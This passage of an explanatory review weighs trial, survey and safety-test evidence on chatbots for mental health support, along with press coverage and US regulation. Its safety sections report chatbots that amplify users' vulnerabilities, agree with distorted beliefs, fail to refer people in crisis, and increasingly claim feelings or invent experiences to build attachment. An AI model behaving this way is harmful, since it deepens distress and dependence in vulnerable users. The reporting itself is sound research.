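Here r is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. If the population average is 6, the volunteers start at 15, and r is 0.6, their expected later score is 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 11.4, a fall of 3.6 points without treatment. With a standard deviation of five points, that is a d of about 0.7. Hull and colleagues also put 57.2% of participants in a "non-responding" group, so the average overstates how much a typical user improved.

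### Chatbots built for treatment

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College ran the first trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI, and published it in March 2025. They used online adverts to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 a chatbot called Therabot, which they had trained on dialogues written to reflect good therapeutic practice, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from C4TBH, the Dartmouth centre behind the trial.

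Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, and the release gives no matching percentages for the waiting list group. If depression symptoms in that group had fallen by 20%, for example, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be due to being in the Therabot group.

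Even the difference between the two groups probably overstates Therabot's benefit, because the comparison group was on a waiting list. People who get a chatbot know they have it and hope it will work, and the results depend on their own ratings of their mood. Daily prompts and a regular task may also help a little, whatever the chatbot writes. People on the waiting list know they have missed out for now, and some may put off seeing a counsellor because they expect help soon. Still, a waiting list is a reasonable comparison for people who would otherwise get nothing. Nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Between Help and Harm*.

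A review of trials in university students shows how much a chatbot's measured effect can depend on what it is compared with. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated trials that compared a chatbot with little or no help from trials that compared it with another chatbot. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

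| Comparison group | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list or low-intensity help | −0.41 (3 trials) | −0.44 (4 trials) |
| Another chatbot | +0.17 (2 trials) | +0.19 (2 trials) |

Both trials in the bottom row compared a newer chatbot, MYLO, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions. MYLO did no better, so perhaps much of the benefit in such trials comes from putting a problem into words. But the 95% interval for depression runs from −0.58 to +0.91, which is wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm. MYLO also follows fixed rules, so the result may not apply to chatbots that use large language models. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low in the top row and very low in the bottom row.

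Only one trial in the top row studied a chatbot that relies fully on a large language model, and it tested that chatbot against group therapy, a much tougher comparison than a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that researchers assigned 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35 to one of three groups for 12 weeks: a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety improved modestly more with Kai than in either of the other groups, and the difference remained three months later. Depression improved more with Kai than on the waiting list, but not more than in group therapy.

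This is the best evidence that a chatbot can help people of roughly the age that Allem and Russell surveyed. Its main weakness is that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but the students who stay in each group may differ. If students stopped answering Kai because they found it useless, but left group therapy mainly because of timetable clashes, the results would overstate Kai's benefit even though dropout was equal.

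Reviews' findings are more consistent for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. It found a d of −0.40 for depression, almost the same as in the student review. For anxiety, eight trials with 1,161 participants gave a d of −0.03, practically zero, compared with Shao and colleagues' −0.44. Different comparison groups or the small number of student trials might explain the gap.

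People who are already well also have little room to improve. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app designed to build on people's strengths and found gains in well-being but no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Its researchers attribute the lack of effect partly to participants not having clinical levels of symptoms at the start. A student who asks ChatGPT about exam nerves once a term would have similarly little room to improve.

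### ChatGPT and other chatbots not built for treatment

The results for treatment chatbots such as Therabot and Kai don't apply to the chatbots that Allem and Russell asked about. Two trials compared ChatGPT with no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) also tested a therapy app called ChatMind. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also tested a counselling chatbot and a self-help e-book.

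Other trials varied how people used a chatbot, or what they did instead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describe trials that gave everyone a chatbot but assigned them different topics. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a Canadian trial of a chatbot designed to act as a caring friend. In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it.

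| Trial | People | Chatbot | Compared with | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults, average age 38 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | No chatbot | 3 weeks | Less depression on one of two scales; no significant effect on anxiety |
| Zhu and colleagues | 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms | ChatGPT | Waiting list | 4 weeks | About 0.8 points less depression on the PHQ-9 (calculated below) |
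| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Llama-3.1-70B | Same chatbot, political topics | 4 weeks | Slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, average age 40 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Same chatbot, topics of their choice | 4 weeks | Slightly more loneliness with personal topics |
| UBC | 296 first-semester students | "Sam", a custom chatbot | Texting a student; keeping a journal | 2 weeks | No better than a journal for loneliness |
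| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | AI assistants, taken away | Giving up AI for one day | 2 weeks | Slightly less loneliness without AI; no change in emotional state |

The trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to what survey respondents described. The researchers told 60 people to talk to ChatGPT three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. Compared with 43 people who had no chatbot, their PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 0.44 standard deviations, almost as much as with the therapy app (0.47).

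That result for ChatGPT is not very solid. The researchers compared ChatGPT with no chatbot on four measures, and only the PHQ-9 showed a significant difference (p = 0.02). A simple correction for four tests multiplies the p-value by four, to 0.08, which is not significant. On a second depression scale, which also measures how much low mood interferes with daily life, the difference was only 0.12. The people without a chatbot also knew they would get the therapy app after three weeks, so they were effectively on a waiting list.

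Zhu and colleagues' abstract compares the counselling chatbot, Nancy, with each of the other groups but does not compare ChatGPT with the waiting list. Subtraction gives an estimate. Nancy users ended up 2.95 PHQ-9 points below the waiting list and 2.13 points below ChatGPT users:

ChatGPT − waiting list = −2.95 − (−2.13) = −0.82 points

Judging by the intervals around the other comparisons, the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so ChatGPT may have had no effect.

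By the same subtraction, people who received the e-book finished about 2.9 points more depressed than people on the waiting list. The book itself probably didn't cause this. Perhaps people who had hoped for a chatbot were disappointed and rated their mood lower, or the most dissatisfied readers were the most likely to complete the final questionnaire. Either problem could also have exaggerated Nancy's benefits.

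Combining the two estimates for ChatGPT, with more weight for the more precise one, gives a d of about −0.28 (interval roughly −0.04 to −0.51), or a little over one point on the PHQ-9. This rough calculation accepts both trials' results as reported. It suggests a benefit smaller than the average for treatment chatbots, and possibly close to zero.

Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial had less encouraging results. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about emotional and personal topics or in debates about UK policy. After a month, those who discussed emotional topics scored slightly worse than the policy group on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

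This does not mean that the emotional conversations did harm, because people who had them were no worse off than participants in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The people who debated policy did slightly better than that group, so the gap may reflect a benefit from debating policy that the emotional conversations didn't provide. But Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random, and it is unclear why debating government policy would make people feel better.

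Chatbots seem better at providing brief relief than lasting change. In the Canadian trial, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but two weeks later only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions of their chatbot lifted mood more after a conversation than colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month and emotional health did not improve. Brief relief may explain why more than nine in ten users in RAND's surveys called chatbot advice at least somewhat helpful, even though trials show little lasting benefit.

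Over the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants also grew sadder about conversations ending, a sign of attachment, while finding the chatbot less likeable or engaging. Combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics made about one more person in every 11 show this pattern, compared with having neither.

In a trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer finished lonelier and socialised less. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, but participants chose how long to talk, so, as in a survey, lonelier people may simply have talked for longer. The researchers randomly assigned only the topic and whether people typed or spoke. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not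 using one, and it did not measure depression or anxiety. Four of its eleven authors worked for OpenAI.

Zhao and colleagues compared people with and without AI, and the small drop in loneliness persisted two weeks after participants could use AI again. However, only 3.2% of the conversations they collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, which adds to the doubt that the result applies to emotional support.

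All of these trials also differ from ordinary use. Participants talked to a chatbot on a schedule, often for a few minutes a day, whereas a survey respondent might ignore ChatGPT for months and then talk to it for four hours after a break-up. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people engage much less with self-guided mental health programs outside research than in trials. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-4o, the model used in two of the trials, so current versions of ChatGPT might do better or worse.

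### How chatbots respond to people in danger

Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but 60 ChatGPT users are too few for that to be very reassuring. When a study of n people records no cases of some harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is approximately

3 / n

If a trial of 60 people records no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would take a trial with about 3,000 chatbot users and no cases. Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Kuta and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

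Safety tests look for rare failures on purpose. Testers write messages that a distressed person might send, or play a patient through a whole conversation, and then score the chatbot's replies. A good reply might recognise the danger, avoid encouraging it and direct the person to urgent help. Because testers choose difficult cases, their failure rates are much higher than the rate across ordinary use:

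share of all conversations that go wrong = share that are risky × failure rate in risky ones

If 1% of conversations involve a crisis and a chatbot fails in 20% of those, 0.2% of all conversations include a mishandled crisis. That could still be many people if millions use the chatbot.

24 Канал reports that the American researchers advise doctors to ask young patients about chatbots, partly to find out whether they are getting harmful advice. Several tests suggest this concern is reasonable. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) describes an evaluation of 810 chatbot conversations in which the chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. For example, a chatbot might agree with a man who is convinced that his friends all secretly despise him, when a good therapist would gently question the belief. Common Sense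 Media (2026) cites its earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which rated all four "Unacceptable" for teenagers' mental health support. That rating concerns younger users than Allem and Russell surveyed. It also applies to the versions available at the time, and companies often change the model behind a chatbot while keeping its name.

In Russell and Allem's 2024 test of questions about alcohol, ChatGPT usually gave accurate information but failed to direct people to help. OpenAI has also since replaced the model they tested.

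Newer models are not necessarily safer in every respect. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model rate each reply from 1 to 10 for attempts to build a relationship with the user, such as joking, claiming feelings or sharing made-up experiences. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The researchers suggest this is partly because developers often train models by rewarding replies that people like in a single short exchange. In the trial, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session.

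In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times, about once for every seven people in the Therabot group, because of safety concerns such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction per 2,000 messages. This is a low rate, but people using ChatGPT on their own have no trial staff to step in. Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

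AI companies are in the best position to count how often users are in distress, but outsiders can rarely check their figures. One example is the developer's estimate, mentioned earlier, that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. Small detection errors can greatly distort an estimate of something this rare. If the detection software wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.01%. If it missed half of the real cases, the true figure could be about twice as high. Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's claim that its latest model handles such messages better, because the company usually chooses both the test and the way to score it.

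### Tests of mental health apps

Apps made for mental health often advertise the clinical expertise and safety procedures that general-purpose chatbots lack, but many are also poorly prepared for a crisis. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored commercial AI apps on seven aspects of crisis support. The average was 24.9 out of 65, rated "Poor", and no app reached "Good", including the highest scorer, Wysa, at 40.3. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of research on such chatbots, found that some studies offered people in crisis only a fixed list of outside services, and several had no way of detecting a crisis. The review warns that people may disclose suicidal thoughts more freely to a chatbot than to a person, which makes a poor reply more dangerous.

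The most alarming figure in press coverage of the new survey is probably a misunderstanding. 24 Канал writes that researchers at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences (NIMHANS) found safety problems in nearly two-thirds of the mental health chatbot apps they examined. It does not name the study, but the most likely source is *Evaluating Characteristics and Quality of Mental Health Apps Available in App Stores*, by Mehrotra, Tripathi and colleagues, who reviewed 350 apps found in Google's and Apple's app stores in October and November 2024. Of these, 228 (65.1%) did not report that any mental health professional had helped to develop them. South First's *Therapy in your pocket* (2026), an Indian news report, correctly says that nearly two-thirds of the apps did not disclose whether professionals were involved.

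An app that doesn't mention a psychologist isn't necessarily unsafe. Its developers may have consulted one without advertising it, and an app that names a psychologist could still respond badly to someone in danger. The review also covered all kinds of mental health apps, not just chatbots. The reviewers would have excluded ChatGPT because they included only apps whose store descriptions offered help with mental health.

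Only 38 of the 350 apps in the review (10.9%) referred to any research, and 54 (15.4%) had no stated policy on sharing data. Fewer than half (139) told users to seek professional help, mostly in a disclaimer, and slightly under a quarter prompted them to do so during use of the app. Users are much more likely to notice a prompt that appears after a high score on a depression questionnaire than a sentence in the terms of use.

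## How the findings were reported and received

As of 5 December 2026, five days after the study was published, the response consisted of early press coverage and the researchers' own recommendations. No outside expert appears to have commented on it publicly. The psychologists who spoke to the Science Media Centre about AI and depression were responding to Perlis and colleagues' study of general AI use, and RAND's researchers have been discussing their own surveys. Detailed criticism will probably take months, because other researchers need time to write to the journal or run their own surveys.

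### Errors in the press coverage

Most early reports give the 34% and 27% figures correctly. Their errors are mainly in headlines, summaries and labels, which are often all that people see of an article in search results or on social media.

| Report | Wording | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience News, page description | 34% "use" chatbots for support | 34% had done so at least once, 27% in the past month |
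| Neuroscience News, summary | "Higher Symptoms Without Professional Care" | No significant link between chatbot use and professional help |
| 24 Канал, headline | Young people "increasingly" turn to AI "instead of psychologists" | One measurement, so no trend, and no significant link with professional help |
| Хусаинов, social media text | More and more young people confide "not in a psychologist but in a chatbot" | The same |
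| Libertad Digital, headline | Using ChatGPT as a psychologist "worsens depression" | Recent users more often had symptoms, for unknown reasons |

Like "turn to" in the Neuroscience News headline, "use" suggests a current habit. The body of the article correctly has "have used", so someone probably lost the distinction while shortening it. But Allem gave the same impression when he said young adults are "routinely turning to" chatbots for emotional support, although the survey's published results don't include how often people did so.

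The phrase "instead of psychologists" is a more serious error, because the survey found no significant difference between users and non-users in whether they turned to professionals. Users were also more likely to turn to friends and family, which isn't suggested by either headline or the social media text.

Libertad Digital overstated the findings the most. Besides claiming that ChatGPT worsens depression, it links chatbots to a lack of medical consultation in its subheading and describes a "clear reluctance" to consult specialists in its article. But being "no more likely" to see a professional doesn't mean being reluctant to see one. The article also states as fact that stigma, cost and poor access push many young adults to AI, while Allem only suggested that they may.

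Europa Press kept much closer to the university's release, including its headline that chatbots "could change" how young adults look for support. That wording is suitably tentative, although a survey that questioned people once can't show a change. Europa Press did not warn readers that the link with symptoms might not be causal. It also put quotation marks around a statement by Allem about regulation that the release had only paraphrased.

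Хусаинов's account is the most careful, despite the social media text that accompanies it. His headline is in the past tense, and he explains that the survey shows a link but not its cause. He adds that people who already feel bad probably turn to chatbots. Studies that followed people over time mostly suggest the same. He also notes that the answers depend on respondents' honesty and memory, and that all the respondents were in the United States.

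24 Канал's article is also more accurate than its headline. It says that the results don't prove causation, that the influence could run in either direction, and that the researchers don't call for people to give up AI support. The page has a second, more accurate title for search engines, about a link between ChatGPT and anxiety. Wong's summary for doctors, published on 3 December, has "report using" in its headline, which is less exact than its description.

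Readers could also confuse the survey with one Gawel had reported two weeks earlier, in which a third of "users" turned to AI for mental health support. That figure is a share of adults who already used generative AI, so the later survey did not confirm it, though someone who saw both headlines might think it had.

### What the researchers recommend

Russell mainly recommends that clinicians ask young patients about chatbots, just as they ask about other sources of health information. According to Europa Press, he thinks these conversations could help clinicians spot misleading or harmful advice and stress the importance of human relationships and professional care. They could also help patients recognise when an AI tool is useful and when they need more support.

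Asking patients about their chatbot use seems sensible and takes little effort, although the survey did not test whether it helps. Many patients won't raise the subject themselves, like the Belgian students who hid their chatbot conversations from their therapists. If asked, a student might mention that ChatGPT has advised her to avoid lectures until her panic attacks stop. Her therapist could then explain that avoiding lectures may make the fear harder to overcome.

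But asking about chatbot use would be a poor substitute for asking about symptoms. In the earlier hypothetical example, a doctor who followed up only past-month users would miss 61% of the people with significant depressive symptoms, and 57% of the patients followed up would not have such symptoms. A screening questionnaire that classifies 85% of people correctly would do much better on both measures.

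Clinicians can also ask only the people they see. In the Syracuse survey by Ueda and colleagues, 27% of people who used AI for support were currently seeing a mental health professional, so asking only in therapy would miss nearly three-quarters of them. Family doctors and college health services could reach some of the others. McBain and colleagues urge parents as well as clinicians to discuss chatbots with young people, and Хусаинов advises parents to ask their adult children calmly and without judgement.

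Allem puts more emphasis on risk, warning that chatbots may give misleading information or respond unsafely in an acute crisis. Other research supports the second concern. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The survey did not examine any chatbot's replies, so Allem's warning is not one of its findings.

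His explanation for why young adults use chatbots also suggests remedies unrelated to AI. If cost and poor access are important reasons, cheaper treatment and shorter waiting lists should reduce the number of people who have only a chatbot to turn to. These changes would be less help to people who find it easier to type "I think I'm depressed" than to say it to someone.

The researchers also call for more research on the safety of chatbots' mental health advice and on its long-term effects on social development and well-being. They want that research to inform safeguards and guidelines for using chatbots.

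### Advice from psychologists' organisations

The American Psychological Association (2025) had already given similar advice in a health advisory, noting that people often use generative AI chatbots for mental health care, although developers did not create them for that purpose. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) describes a paper whose authors urge therapists to ask what patients get from chatbots and what they don't. Vaile Wright of the association called their recommendations "very aligned" with the advisory.

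The American Psychological Association has since produced a guide for patients and an article for clinicians on how to raise the subject, *Discussing AI use in therapy*. According to epocrates' summary for doctors, *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), the association uses the guide to tell patients to check AI advice and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or time with other people. epocrates also advises clinicians to watch for dependency and for chatbots that reinforce distorted thinking.

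Patients will find some of this advice easier to follow than the rest. They can check a chatbot's sleep tips against a health service's website, but they can't look up whether ChatGPT is right to agree that their friends are probably tired of them, and a depressed person may be especially ready to believe it. The advice to limit use is reasonable given the concern that chatbots reduce time spent with other people, but the experimental evidence for it, mainly from Zhao and colleagues, is thin.

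*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for primary care and psychiatry, suggests that clinicians first ask what the patient wants from the chatbot, then find out whether the patient is using it safely and whether it supplements or replaces professional care. The Rutgers and Harvard survey could not determine whether chatbots were supplementing or replacing care for young adults as a group, but a clinician can ask each patient.

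The American Psychological Association released a survey of more than 1,200 licensed psychologists along with its patient guide. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second* gives the figure as 77%.

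This is a share of psychologists and says little about the share of patients. If each patient has the same probability p of mentioning AI, independently of the others, the chance that a psychologist with n patients hears about it from at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a psychologist with 40 patients, that chance reaches 77% when p is about 3.6%. By the same calculation, a third of psychologists could have a patient who treats AI as a second therapist even if only about 1% of patients do. The true shares could be much higher, because some psychologists will have heard about it from many patients and others will have patients who don't mention it.

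The association's release suggests that many patients are using AI to supplement professional care. Psychologists are likely to notice this, but much less likely to learn that a patient stopped coming because ChatGPT seemed good enough. Their answers therefore can't show how many people have replaced a therapist with a chatbot.

*Discussing AI use in therapy* opens with a suggestion from Sentio, an institute whose research it draws on, that general-purpose chatbots may now be the world's largest source of emotional support. That might be true if chatbots are compared with single organisations, such as a national health service or a helpline, but it is hard to believe if friends and family are included. In the Syracuse survey, people named family as a usual source of support about three times as often as they named generative AI tools.

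### The wider debate in 2026

Researchers and medical bodies were already debating how to respond when the new survey came out. The American Medical Association, which publishes *JAMA Network Open*, called on Congress to act after RAND's survey. Ryan McBain, who led RAND's research, also wants more regulation. In NBC News' *Around 1 in 5 young people use AI chatbots for mental health*, he said that federal law requires "basically zero safety or quality standards". But he sees good uses for chatbots, such as finding tools for meditation or sleep.

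Hao Yu, a survey researcher Powell interviewed in August 2026, was more hopeful. He thinks chatbots may help make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided their advice is sound. That condition matters because the trial evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, which is what most people have on their phones, than for chatbots built for treatment. Someone on a four-month waiting list may benefit from a chatbot's help with a sleep routine, but the chatbot can't prescribe medication or check on them if they stop replying.

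The American public is more doubtful. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or help people who use them for support with three problems.

| Reason for seeking support | Hurt more | Help more | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% | 18% | 31% |

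More people chose "hurt" than "help" for every problem, but never a majority, and around three in ten were unsure. The gap is narrowest for stress. For two answers to the same question, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √([p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n)

The gap for stress is 7 percentage points, plus or minus about 2.4. Weighting would widen the margin somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

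The poll measured people's beliefs about chatbots, which may come more from news reports than from experience. Pew's researchers mention the high-profile cases that preceded the poll, and a headline like Libertad Digital's would presumably push opinion further in the same direction. RAND's surveys found that people who have used chatbots for support are much more positive, but neither group's opinion can show whether chatbots help. The poll may still matter for policy, because politicians pay attention to public opinion. Yam notes that views differed by age and race, so young adults who confide in a chatbot may face less disapproval from friends than from their parents.

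### Whether chatbots are unregulated

Allem accurately states that chatbots remain largely unregulated as medical devices. Neuroscience News overstates this by leaving out "as medical devices" in its summary, which says young adults rely on "unregulated AI tools". Хусаинов's claim that nobody checks chatbots' answers about mental health is also too strong. Developers and outside researchers do test those answers, though no federal regulator has to approve ChatGPT's replies to someone with depression before the public can use it.

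US law generally treats software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent mainly by what the maker claims. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for panic disorder would normally need the FDA's permission, while one that sells a similar chatbot as a general assistant normally would not, even if thousands of its customers use it during panic attacks. The FDA also generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone if they are marketed only for such things as relaxation or better sleep.

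In its advisory, the American Psychological Association identifies a weakness in current regulation, citing researchers who argue that it does not address the difference between what these products are for and how people use them. When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not yet authorised any.

Other laws do apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, for instance by advertising a chatbot as a licensed therapist. Several states also passed laws in 2025 that deal with chatbots and mental health more directly:

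- Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and Nevada barred AI providers from presenting their systems as capable of giving professional mental health care.
- New York and California required operators of "companion" chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California defines these chatbots partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs, which could cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as Character.AI.

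The laws in Illinois and Nevada restrict what companies offer and advertise, so a 22-year-old in Chicago can still ask ChatGPT how to cope with a panic attack. The New York and California rules are more relevant to the people Allem and Russell surveyed, because those rules cover what happens when a user is in danger, whatever the company calls its product. Some of California's other protections, such as regular reminders to take a break, apply only to users the company knows are under 18, which excludes everyone in the survey.

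Rules based on intended use also put the heaviest burden on developers who say openly that their chatbot treats depression, and who therefore have the most reason to test it in trials. A company can avoid much of that burden by making no medical claims, even if far more depressed people use its chatbot.
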